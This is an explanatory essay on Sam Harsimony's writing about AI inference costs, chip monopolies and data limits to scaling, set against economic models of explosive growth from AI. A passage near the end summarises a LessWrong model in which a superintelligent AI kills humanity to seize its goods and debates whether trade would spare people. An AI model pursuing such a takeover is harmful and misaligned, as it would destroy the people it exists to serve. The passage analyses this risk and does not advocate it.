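# Sam Harsimony on AI, automation and economic growth

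## Harsimony's writing and the question of explosive growth

Sam Harsimony writes *Splitting Infinity*, a newsletter on science, space, economics and policy. Some of its posts discuss what AI models cost to build and run, who can profit from them, and what holds back their improvement. Over the same years, economists have argued about whether AI could cause explosive growth, meaning that the world economy would grow around ten times faster than it does today. Harsimony's posts on costs, prices and technical limits bear on this question because cheap AI labor and automated research are the developments that growth theorists most often expect to set off such an acceleration.

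### The newsletter and its method

The newsletter directory Reletter lists 60 issues of *Splitting Infinity*, all free, and gives its tagline as "Roadmapping a better future for everything". The issues include *Politicians shouldn't write tax policy*, numbered collections of links, and *From growing things to making things*, which opens with biology, though its title suggests an essay on economic development.

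Harsimony usually takes a proposed technology and estimates whether it could ever pay for itself. *The economics of space tethers* examines how much cheaper space travel would be with a rotating cable in orbit that could catch a rocket and fling it onward. Harsimony is also skeptical of data centers in orbit. They need the same chips, radiators and solar panels as data centers on the ground, plus a launch at about $3,000 a kilogram. Energy accounts for only 5 to 10% of a data center's costs, so even free sunlight would save little. Harsimony estimates that launch costs would have to fall to about $35 a kilogram for solar power in orbit to break even.

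Harsimony also posts and comments on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated the prospects and dangers of AI. Harsimony argues there that a labor-saving machine is worth buying when human time is expensive, but robots good enough to do the housework would also make human labor cheap, which weakens the reason to buy one. Harsimony also thinks robots don't make labor free, because demand for a robot's other uses bids up its price, so it earns something like a wage. When a reader asked for a more hopeful picture, Harsimony expressed hope that AI would create enough abundance for people to pursue wild ideas that make no profit.

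### Four posts on AI and computing

Harsimony's fullest statement on the AI business is *Economic futures for LLM inference*, a post about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It distinguishes the cost of training, the one-time computation that produces a model, from the cost of inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. The argument also relies on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download and run. A company can use such a model to sell inference without having paid for training. Harsimony argues that bigger training runs will bring disappointing returns, that competition will make AI work very cheap, and that AI companies will turn to automating their customers' particular tasks. Harsimony discussed the same ideas on Bluesky, a social network, in November 2025, which gives the essay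 an approximate date.

Harsimony develops the last step of that argument in a separate essay, *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, which was on LessWrong by October 2025. RL (reinforcement learning) is training by reward, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do any feasible task. Harsimony contrasts two kinds of company. Some pursue AGI and expect profits to follow, while others build a benchmark for one problem at a time and train a model to solve it.

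In *On AI Scaling*, Harsimony argues mainly that the data a model learns from sets a ceiling on what it can do. The post discusses o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, so it is no older than that. A model that learns chess from the moves of players rated 2000 on the Elo scale, for example, will approach that rating and settle there, however much computing power its makers add. A model that trains on text it has written gains no new information, and Harsimony concludes that this alone cannot lead to runaway self-improvement. The exception is work that a computer can check, such as winning a game, running code or verifying a proof. A model can set itself such tasks and mark the results, and Harsimony sees no fixed ceiling there, although each further gain takes longer than the last.

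Harsimony argues that an automated AI researcher would bring a burst of progress but change rather little after that. In Harsimony's view, training methods are already converging, so the automated researcher would quickly fix their remaining errors and then be limited by the data. This assumes that little remains to be discovered about methods and that automation would not do much to relieve the shortage of good data. The second assumption looks weak by the post's own account, because machines could supply much of the new data Harsimony expects, which would come from simulations, from robots acting in the world, and from mathematics, code and games that models can check for themselves.

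Harsimony does think AI could eventually do any task, though, and claims in the same post that a large dataset with few errors is enough to train a model for it. Getting there would take laborious work on bigger datasets and better benchmarks, and would require much of the semiconductor industry and academia.

The fourth post, *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, applies this thinking to hardware. Harsimony starts from the view that technological breakthroughs are "rare and decreasing". People try many ways of making a product, settle on the efficient one, and move their inventive effort elsewhere. Farmers, for example, first learned to plant, then to breed better crops, make fertilizer, and automate the harvest. Chips are now well along the same path, since transistors are only dozens of atoms wide and smaller ones leak more current. Harsimony expects the cost of computing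 to flatten out in perhaps 30 years, after which the best techniques would spread everywhere and computing would become very cheap.

In Harsimony's view, AI would not keep the trend going. Important steps in laying out a chip are NP-hard problems, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Harsimony mentions a report that an AI system Google uses in chip design shortened the wires on one chip by 6.2%. This helps, but a company gets the benefit only once per design, so it would not recur if designs stopped changing.

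Harsimony calls the post rambling and admits to being less certain than usual. One reader commented that much of the reasoning amounts to "if it were possible, someone would have figured it out by now". The objection has some force against the survey of rival kinds of computer, where Harsimony does argue partly from the fact that many people have failed to make them work, but less against the argument from the size of atoms.

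None of the four posts contains a model of economic growth or a forecast of world output. Any implications for growth therefore have to be inferred from Harsimony's claims about data, chips and prices.

### What explosive growth means

Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times faster than it does today, and researchers usually set the threshold at 30% a year. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and 2% is typical of rich countries. Because growth compounds, these rates lead to very different levels of output over time. An economy's doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1 plus the growth rate.

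| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times as large |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times as large |

The last column matters for Harsimony's forecast about chips. A plateau in computing costs 30 years from now would come too late to prevent explosive growth that started soon, because the economy could have grown several hundredfold by then. The claims about data and automated research challenge the idea of explosive growth more directly, since they concern whether growth would accelerate at all.

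A large gain in output is also different from a lasting rise in the growth rate. If AI makes the economy 30% more productive and businesses take ten years to adopt it, annual growth will be about 2.7 percentage points higher for that decade and then return to its previous rate. Many technologies could follow this pattern and still be very valuable. For growth to stay at 30% a year, the economy would need a new gain of that size every year.

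In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI automation could cause explosive growth. They compare such an acceleration to that of the Industrial Revolution and identify three things that might drive it. One is a return to increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. This can happen because a larger workforce has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. For most of history, richer societies also became more populous, so growth in output led to more people and more ideas. Modern societies broke this feedback loop by having fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, because people can turn extra output into more AI workers by building more computers.

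The other two drivers that Erdil and Besiroglu identify are the speed at which the AI workforce could expand and the jump in output if a great deal of automation happened in a short period. They weigh these drivers against nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

### Automating production and automating research

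Economists distinguish automating production from automating research because the two speed up growth in different ways. In their review of the literature on AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek write that AI in production lets capital "self-replicate" and AI in research lets it "self-improve".

In an ordinary economy, machines need people to work them, so with a fixed number of workers each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the workers' jobs, labor can grow along with the machines, and the diminishing returns go away. That does not make growth explosive by itself. In a hypothetical economy, machines do all the work, and $100 worth of them produces $33 of output a year. If people reinvest a quarter of that output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the stock of machines and output both grow by about 3% a year. With the same saving and wear, 30% growth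 would require $100 of machines to produce $140 a year. Reinvesting all output would raise growth to 28%, but it would leave people nothing to consume.

Research can change that example, because better technology lets the same machines produce more or makes them cheaper to build. When AI does the research, this can create a feedback loop in which better technology leads to more or better research, which improves technology further. The strength of this loop depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Harsimony's view that breakthroughs are rare and decreasing implies that they become harder to find quickly, at least within any one product. It is less clear whether this holds for the whole economy, since Harsimony also expects inventive effort to move on to new products.

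In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Philip Trammell warned that the discussion relies too much on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which only a shortage of research inputs limits technological progress. If that is right, automating researchers removes the limit. Trammell suggested that a Schumpeterian model may be closer to the truth in some settings. In such models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, firms do research to gain a temporary advantage over their rivals, so the pace of invention depends on the profits they expect as well as on the supply of researchers.

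### Substitutes, complements and the labor share

Both routes also depend on how well AI can substitute for other inputs. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can add. If half of a project's time goes to calculation and half to laboratory work that only people can do, an AI that finishes the calculation instantly cuts the project's length in half. Making that AI a thousand times better saves no more time, because the laboratory work still takes just as long.

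Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call such bottlenecks "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth. Economists measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily users switch between inputs when relative prices change. A value below 1 means that the inputs are complements, as Jones and Tonetti assume the tasks that make up the economy are.

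The same number helps determine who gets the income. The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anton Korinek explained that if AI can substitute for more and more labor, the capital share will grow and the labor share will shrink. He also accepted the host's comparison with a chemical reaction, which stops when one ingredient runs out. In this comparison, capital becomes the scarce ingredient once AI does the work. If people and AI remain complements, the tasks that still need a human can instead take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

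Pay can rise even when the labor share falls. If output doubles while the labor share drops from 60% to 40%, workers as a group earn a third more. If output grows by only a fifth, the same drop cuts their earnings by a fifth.

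## Harsimony's case: costly training, cheap AI work and task-by-task automation

In *Economic futures for LLM inference*, Harsimony considers how chipmakers, AI companies and their customers will divide the gains from AI. The post responds to talk of an AI bubble, which Harsimony finds muddled because people won't define "AI" or "bubble". Harsimony argues that companies selling inference will struggle to become as dominant as earlier tech giants because their suppliers take much of the profit, rivals offer nearly the same product, and better techniques could leave them with the wrong hardware.

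### Monopolies in the chip supply chain

Harsimony describes chip production as a serial monopoly, in which a different firm controls each of several successive stages and adds its own markup. Harsimony expects this to last because the work is so difficult and specialized. A few firms also dominate the software that chip designers and factories use. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, buys enough to hold down some of its suppliers' prices.

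Two monopolies in a row can be worse for customers than one. Suppose the price of AI work is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to produce. A single company that makes the chips and sells the AI work makes a profit of (P − 20) × Q. It makes the most, 1,600, by selling 40 units at 60 each.

Now suppose a chipmaker sells to a separate AI company at a price w. The AI company treats w as its cost per unit, so it maximizes its profit by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The chipmaker anticipates this and chooses the w that maximizes (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which is 60. The AI company then sells 20 units at 80. The chipmaker earns 800 and the AI company earns 400, less in total than the single company earned. Customers buy half as many units and pay more for each. This happens because each firm ignores how much its markup reduces the other's sales.

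Harsimony expects competition to push AI companies' profits close to zero. In the example, they would resell at cost, and the chipmaker would again do best by charging 60. Customers would buy 40 units, and the chipmaker would earn the whole 1,600. The price would fall to 20 only if chipmakers competed as well.

| Market | Price | Units sold | Chipmakers' profit | AI companies' profit | Customers' gain |
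|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company does both | 60 | 40 | 1,600 combined | (combined) | 800 |
| Two monopolies in series | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Monopoly chipmaker, competing AI companies | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| Competition in both | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |

The customers' gain is the most they would have paid for the units they bought, minus what they did pay.

Harsimony says big AI companies would benefit from, among other things, more competition in chipmaking or a merger of the serial monopoly into a single one. The example supports the point about competition only if AI companies keep some market power. A single AI company buying from competing chipmakers would earn the 1,600, but it would still earn nothing if it had competitors too.

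### Rivals, copies and smaller models

Harsimony writes that roughly a dozen companies can produce leading models and that the models are becoming harder to tell apart. Harsimony expects selling inference to become like selling embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text for uses such as search. Companies still sell embeddings but make little money from them.

With open-weight models, anyone who can afford the chips and run them efficiently can enter the market. Harsimony says these models trail the best ones by about three months on benchmarks, but estimates in a footnote that the true gap is six to eight months. Many open-weight models seem tuned to do well on benchmarks, and their scores can drop when another company runs them on a different setup.

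Rivals can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is hard to prevent, and governments may try to steal models. All this shortens the time a company has to recover the cost of training. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run and keeps its lead for six months would need to earn about $170 million a month beyond its running costs to break even in that time.

Companies that buy hardware today are also betting that future models will need similar hardware. Harsimony thinks small models are the clearest danger to that bet, because researchers keep fitting similar performance into less memory. GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, would still be useful, but different equipment might be better if tiny models became the norm. Harsimony allows that a larger model could be good enough to justify its extra cost, but saw no sign of this at the time. It was also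 unclear whether customers would pay more for better models, since companies were holding prices steady to attract users.

### Why training can disappoint while scaling laws hold

Harsimony predicts that scaling laws will continue to hold and that training will therefore bring disappointing returns, although AI companies often cite these laws as a reason to spend more. A scaling law describes only how much a model's prediction error falls as its makers use more computation, and that fall can be predictable but still very small for the money spent.

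Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses figures from OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, in which error was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. The corresponding increases were about 2,000-fold for data and 8,000-fold for parameters.

The exact increase in computation depends on the estimate. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses later measurements in which error falls faster as models and datasets grow together. With the paper's working exponent of 0.3 for both model and dataset size, halving the error takes about 100 times as much computation. That is far less than a million times as much, but each further halving would multiply the computation by about 100 again.

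Companies can offset some of this by using computation more efficiently. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that the computation in a scaling law is an abstract quantity whose practical cost depends on hardware, algorithms and systems. Forethought cites estimates that training computation was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed by about a factor of three each year, which together act like a twelvefold annual increase. At that pace, the error would halve in about five and a half years even under the harsher law, but the largest training run would then use about 2,300 times as much computation.

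A small fall in prediction error can still make a model much more useful. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and one mistake ruins the whole job. It will finish a 500-step job about 0.7% of the time. Cutting the mistakes by 11% raises that to about 1.1%, and halving them raises it to 8%. This is only an illustration, because prediction error and mistakes on a job are different measures and need not fall together. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the harsher law, each increase would cut prediction error by only 19%, yet Forethought describes both steps as perceptible leaps.

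Forethought adds that financial returns could grow much faster than technical quality. If revenue grew faster than spending on computation, a few companies would have reason to invest as much as they could, and revenue from each model could fund the next. This could continue until power, chips or data ran short. It might last until AI could improve itself, an outcome Harsimony doubts.

Hao and Merrill test whether the spending makes sense by modeling a company that chooses how much to train an AI model, then sells its output to customers who each need a certain level of quality. If each doubling of quality brings in the same number of new customers, companies are already spending more on training than would maximize their profits. Current spending makes sense only if demand keeps rising almost in proportion to quality. They estimate that each doubling of quality would have to raise the highest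 price customers will pay by at least 70%.

The result is even less favorable if data is the limit, as Harsimony argues in *On AI Scaling*. In that case, doubling the available data would justify about four times the spending on training, but doubling hardware efficiency would halve the justified spending, because the company would have no new data to use the extra computation on. Hao and Merrill find that current spending trends do not maximize profit under this condition. They also assume that the seller has no competitors. A company with rivals would usually keep less of the value it creates, which strengthens Harsimony's point, though companies competing for the lead might overspend anyway.

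### Four businesses for AI companies

Harsimony expects companies to keep selling inference to the public while they look for better business elsewhere, and describes four possibilities. One is that a few companies capture most of the demand and earn monopoly profits, as Google did in search. Larger companies have lower inference costs because they can process more requests in each batch, and a single pass through the model's parameters serves the whole batch. If a pass costs $1, for example, a batch of 10 costs 10 cents per request and a batch of 100 costs one cent.

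But this advantage is limited because the server must also store intermediate results for each request, known as the KV cache, which eventually fill its fastest memory. Long documents and long chains of reasoning fill it sooner. If the memory in the example holds only 100 requests, a company with millions of customers saves no more per request from batching than one with just enough customers to fill each batch. Large companies would still have other advantages, such as spreading the parts of one model across many chips. Harsimony leaves open whether the gains will level off soon enough for many companies to survive.

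AI companies could also sell inference in bulk to large businesses, which may commit to one provider in exchange for lower prices. AI companies could help customers automate particular tasks, which Harsimony calls RL-as-a-service. Finally, they could sell a personal device with its own powerful GPU, which would appeal to people who want an assistant to respond instantly.

### The path to cheap inference

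Harsimony then describes how the industry might reach that point. Large AI companies spend heavily on hardware and research in the hope of big gains from scaling. When the returns disappoint, they cut back and turn to inference and RL-as-a-service. They sell the GPUs they no longer need for training, so GPU prices fall. Share prices fall too if investors had been counting on revenue from AGI. Without huge training runs to keep the leaders ahead, everyone else catches up, and competition makes inference about 100 times cheaper. The big companies then give up on building AGI.

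The post does not show how Harsimony arrived at a hundredfold fall in price, and competition alone is unlikely to produce it. If an AI company charges twice what inference costs to provide, removing its markup only halves the price. Cheaper chips, smaller models and more efficient servers would have to provide the remaining fiftyfold reduction. Harsimony expects second-hand GPUs to flood the market and models to shrink, so a fall of that size is possible, but a monopoly chipmaker could keep new chips expensive.

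Harsimony says that this path is "already happening" and treats Anthropic's focus on writing code as an early sign. The example is weak evidence. Programming is a large part of AI research, so a company trying to build AGI would also want AI that writes code.

Harsimony doesn't think a crash is inevitable, describing flagship models as already profitable and saying companies will be safe if they expand their hardware in line with demand for inference. This means spending less on research and large training runs, competing hard for customers, and spreading the cost of hardware over more years in the accounts. That last measure helps only if the chips stay useful for longer, which is hard to reconcile with Harsimony's warning that new models could make them a bad investment.

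In Harsimony's view, a crash would also be bad for AI, even if it left behind plenty of cheap GPUs. Revenue from AI pays for research, better chips and new factories, and draws talented people into the field. Harsimony thinks a short bust could set progress back by a decade. The path Harsimony describes also might not happen if the big companies stay on top, whether because of low interest rates, government subsidies or regulation that keeps out small firms, or because they hire researchers to keep their results secret.

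### AI workers and their wages

Harsimony's view of work follows from these differences in cost and speed. Cheap, slow inference from large data centers suits what Harsimony calls asynchronous AI workers, which take a job and return it later. Someone who needs a thousand documents checked by morning can accept a delay of several minutes on each one. Faster, more expensive inference makes sense for a person editing a document with an AI assistant, who can't wait that long.

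Harsimony argues that automation would remain difficult because each task presents its own challenges, and that this difficulty gives whoever automates a task a "moat", or protection from competitors. For example, a company that teaches a model to handle one insurer's claims would need to learn the insurer's rules, collect examples and find a way to check the results. A rival that rented an equally good model would still have to do the same work. Harsimony therefore expects many providers of such services, even as inference becomes a cheap commodity.

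Harsimony has also suggested measuring the "wage" of an AI model that does programming. One way to calculate it would be to divide the cost of the model's work by the time a person would need for the same job. If a job takes a programmer four hours and a model can do it with $10 of inference, the model's wage is $2.50 per hour of human work replaced. If inference became 100 times cheaper, the wage would fall to 2.5 cents. The calculation would also have to include the cost of checking the work. If a programmer paid $60 an hour spends half an hour checking it, the job costs $40 in total, and would still cost about $30 if inference were almost free.

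### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Harsimony raised trade between people and AI in a comment on *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post about conflict. The post models an economy in which people own and trade goods, but nobody produces anything. One trader is a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. The post proves that killing them and taking their goods is always an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

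Harsimony praised the model's clarity but suggested adding production. People might have a comparative advantage in making some goods, meaning that they give up less of other things to make them than the AI does. The AI might then gain more by keeping people alive and trading with them, or even by helping them become more productive. The objection is reasonable because killing people would also end their future production, which the model leaves out. But it doesn't settle the question, because the AI might be able to produce more with their land and energy than it could get by trading. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on the same forum, makes the related point that the theorem compares trade only with being left alone, not with theft.

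Harsimony returned to the dangers of AI in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, which illustrates and adapts another model by Chad Jones. Jones asks whether society should pursue AI if it brings faster growth but also a risk to human existence, which is a different question from how fast the economy will grow. Harsimony assumes for the analysis that society can make that decision collectively, but calls this "a big if".

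Even in a peaceful economy, comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or plan 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or plan two repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each repair it plans, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade at four reports per plan, the person can spend an hour planning two repairs and exchange the plans for eight reports, instead of writing one report alone.

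But the person may still be unable to live on that income. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1 and it can plan repairs for five cents each, nobody will pay the person, who plans two an hour, more than ten cents an hour. If the price of the AI's time fell a hundredfold, that limit would fall to a tenth of a cent. The person's pay would buy as many reports as before, but it might not buy food or housing, whose prices also depend on land and materials. Wages could stay higher if chips were scarce enough to keep the AI's time expensive, or if people could move to work that AI still couldn't do.

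*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* uses horses to illustrate the problem. Once machines could replace them, horses were not always worth the cost of their hay. The usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that every worker survives, whatever they earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. It concludes that people may need income from something other than work. Harsimony's comment was about whether an AI would benefit from keeping people alive, so it does not claim that trade would pay them a living wage.

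### Low profits and large benefits

AI could benefit the economy substantially even if AI companies earn low profits and disappoint their investors. In the chip example, the total gain to companies and customers is largest when everyone competes, in which case companies earn nothing and customers gain 3,200. When a single company controls the market, it earns 1,600 and customers gain 800.

Very cheap inference doesn't guarantee a huge benefit either. If the cost in the fully competitive market falls a hundredfold, from 20 to 0.2, customers' gain rises by only 56%, from 3,200 to about 4,980. The increase is limited because customers in the example want no more than 100 units even when AI work is free. If AI could do many more kinds of work, they would want far more of it, and the benefit could be much larger.

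Low profits could also slow later progress by removing companies' reason to fund better models. If companies stopped large training runs, customers would have cheap access to roughly the abilities of existing models. New abilities would come mainly from RL-as-a-service, smaller models and research that didn't need huge budgets. Growth would then depend heavily on how quickly businesses could automate successive tasks and how much of the effort spent on one they could reuse for the next.

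## How models of explosive growth compare with Harsimony's case

Economists who model AI and growth have to specify how quickly machines take over tasks, how hard new ideas are to find and how much people invest. *Economic futures for LLM inference* does not mention these models, so readers can only infer whether it supports or challenges them from Harsimony's claims about prices, data and competition.

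### When machines can replace workers

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) starts with an economy in which machines can do any worker's job. Total output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one machine and one worker can produce. People can keep building machines while the number of workers stays roughly fixed, so machines end up producing almost everything and the labor share, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero.

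Growth accelerates if technology keeps raising A. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, growth rises from 3% to 30% a year once $100 worth of machines produces $140 a year instead of $33. This would take about 49 years if A rose by 3% a year, or about 15 years at 10%.

Wages could rise or fall. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, extra machines don't raise a worker's pay. If people remain even slightly better suited to some work, a growing stock of machines makes that work more valuable, and pay can rise quickly even as labor's share of income falls. But pay can fall if owners buy robots instead of the equipment that people work with.

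The table gives the long-run results that Trammell and Korinek derive when new technology mainly improves machines.

| Machines and people are | Scarce natural resources | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | No | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Rise ever faster |
| Perfect substitutes | No | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Stagnate |
| Close substitutes | Yes | Higher but steady | Falls toward zero | May rise or fall |
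| Perfect substitutes | Yes | Higher but steady | Falls toward zero | Fall toward zero |

Steady growth could still be very fast. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If their share were a constant 5% and machines did all the work, technological progress of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when the economy still needs workers and capital earns a third of income. Ever more machines would share the same land and materials, so each extra worker would add less to output and workers could lose out.

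Harsimony's forecast of very cheap inference supports this route to faster growth, since a hundredfold fall in the price of AI work would make many more tasks worth automating. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages would eventually make full automation profitable even if robots never became cheaper. Harsimony agrees that AI could eventually do any task, but expects automation to spread more slowly because each task will need its own data and engineering. Cheap inference also does little to automate physical work until someone builds suitable robots.

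### A feedback loop in research

Automated research could raise A itself. In the simplest version, technology's growth rate is proportional to A^e. Better technology makes research more productive, which raises e, while ideas get harder to find, which lowers it. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes two years.

| e | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
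|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 12 years |
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 2.3 years | 7 years | 40 years |

At e = 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15.5 years, or 7.7 times the length of the first. No real economy could do this, because something missing from the equation would run short, but growth could become explosive long before that happened. At e = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so technology keeps improving, but at a slowing rate.

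In the model that Trammell and Korinek use, e equals λ − β when machines take over research but production still needs workers. λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β is about a third for the whole economy. If λ is 1, then β is 3 and e is −2, so each doubling takes four times as long as the last and automating research alone would not sustain rapid growth. For semiconductors, the ratio is about 5, which would make e positive, but the estimate of 5 assumes that chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries.

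Even with a negative e, there could be an initial surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

Harsimony likewise expects automated research to bring a burst of progress and then change little, but for a different reason: the data would run short. Trammell and Korinek consider the similar possibility that research may need information that comes only from real economic activity, in which case even a huge number of virtual Einsteins would eventually run out of things to learn from. Harsimony's argument supports that version of the model over one in which software improves without new information. It doesn't rule out explosive growth, though, because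 a larger economy would also generate more information.

### Feedback between industries

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Tom Davidson examined whether explosive growth is possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many linked kinds of research. Its model includes a technological feedback loop between industries, so better software can speed up chip research and better chips can speed up software research. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

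Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone. In terms of the one-sector example, suppose software research by itself gives e = −0.1, so its progress slows. If better chips and higher output add 0.3, the total is 0.2, and progress accelerates.

Trammell and Korinek give a simpler condition that shows how the economic loop works. They take output to be proportional to A × K^α, where a higher α means that output depends more on capital. Better technology raises output, part of which people invest in capital, so K ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If research uses that capital, e becomes λ/(1−α) − β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, progress accelerates once α exceeds two thirds. Automating production raises α, so it can make the research loop explosive even when ideas are quickly getting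 harder to find.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if people automate tasks fast enough.

The result leaves much open, because the 5% figure describes a modest amount of automation outside software, but the simulation also assumes that AI can do all of the software research. Past trends in AI progress also depended partly on rapidly growing budgets, so the economic loop would be weaker if companies cut research spending, as Harsimony predicts. The technological loop would also be weaker if the argument about data is right.

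These objections apply to some loops more than others. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. Harsimony's forecast of a plateau in computing costs challenges the chip technology loop, but only in the long run. It has little bearing on the chip production loop, because building more factories for existing chips does not require the same kind of breakthrough. Expensive chips and weak demand would be a more serious obstacle to that loop.

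### The number of AI workers and the money to build them

Researchers at Epoch AI have focused on how quickly people could expand an AI workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explained why such an expansion could restore the old link between output and population. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with a later model, GATE, which adds the effects of investment in AI, better chips and better algorithms.

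In GATE's default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70%. Growth can accelerate this early partly because people can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI takes over 30% of them. If all the workers share the other 70%, they can produce about 43% more. Over two years, that would be growth of about 20% a year, although growth would slow afterward if automation stopped.

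Potlogea and Ho test three obstacles: developers may not receive all the value of their research, investors may be unsure how much automation is possible, and workers may be unable to change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. But they consider some of the model's predictions far too aggressive, including its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027.

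GATE's fast growth depends on very high investment. Its simulations imply that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their jobs sooner could justify a large expense. If developers keep only part of the value of their research and investors are uncertain about automation, the optimal investment falls to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why actual investment is so much lower.

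Harsimony's account of competition suggests one answer, that AI companies would not collect most of those gains. In GATE, this does not fully explain the gap, because assuming that developers capture less of the value barely changes investment in 2025 unless investors are also uncertain.

Harsimony's claim about disappointing returns to training is a more serious challenge, because if it is true, extra spending might automate fewer tasks than GATE assumes. GATE also leaves out market power. If a monopoly kept chips expensive, people would build fewer AI workers, so Harsimony's description of the supply chain is another reason to expect slower growth than GATE predicts.

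### Research that has to happen in order

Even a vast number of AI researchers might not speed up research proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams doing the same work produce little more than one, because an idea only needs to be discovered once. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them and combine what they learn.

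Some steps also can't start until others finish. If a project needs 100 day-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the last, it takes 100 days whether it has ten researchers or a million. Faster chips could shorten each experiment, and better simulations might let researchers run some of them at the same time. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible parallelization technology.

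If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, growth may rise without accelerating indefinitely.

AI researchers would have some advantages, since they can share code and experiment logs immediately and a new copy doesn't need years of education. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having many of them. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents start to duplicate work.

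This limit is separate from Harsimony's argument about data, since researchers could have plenty of data and still have to wait for an experiment. It also means that cheap, slow inference would not speed up a chain of decisions in which each one depends on the last, though it would suit thousands of independent literature searches.

### Weak links

Essential tasks that automation leaves untouched can limit an economy's output, just as they can limit a research project's progress. Suppose output is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), where K is the work that machines do and L is the work that only people can do. If both equal 1, output is 1. Raising K to 10 increases output to about 1.8, and raising it to 100 increases it to about 1.98. Unless L also rises, output stays below 2 however large K becomes.

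This is a case of the weak links model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. They prefer a value of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks more severe. At that value, making machines infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth, but at 0.75 output would more than triple.

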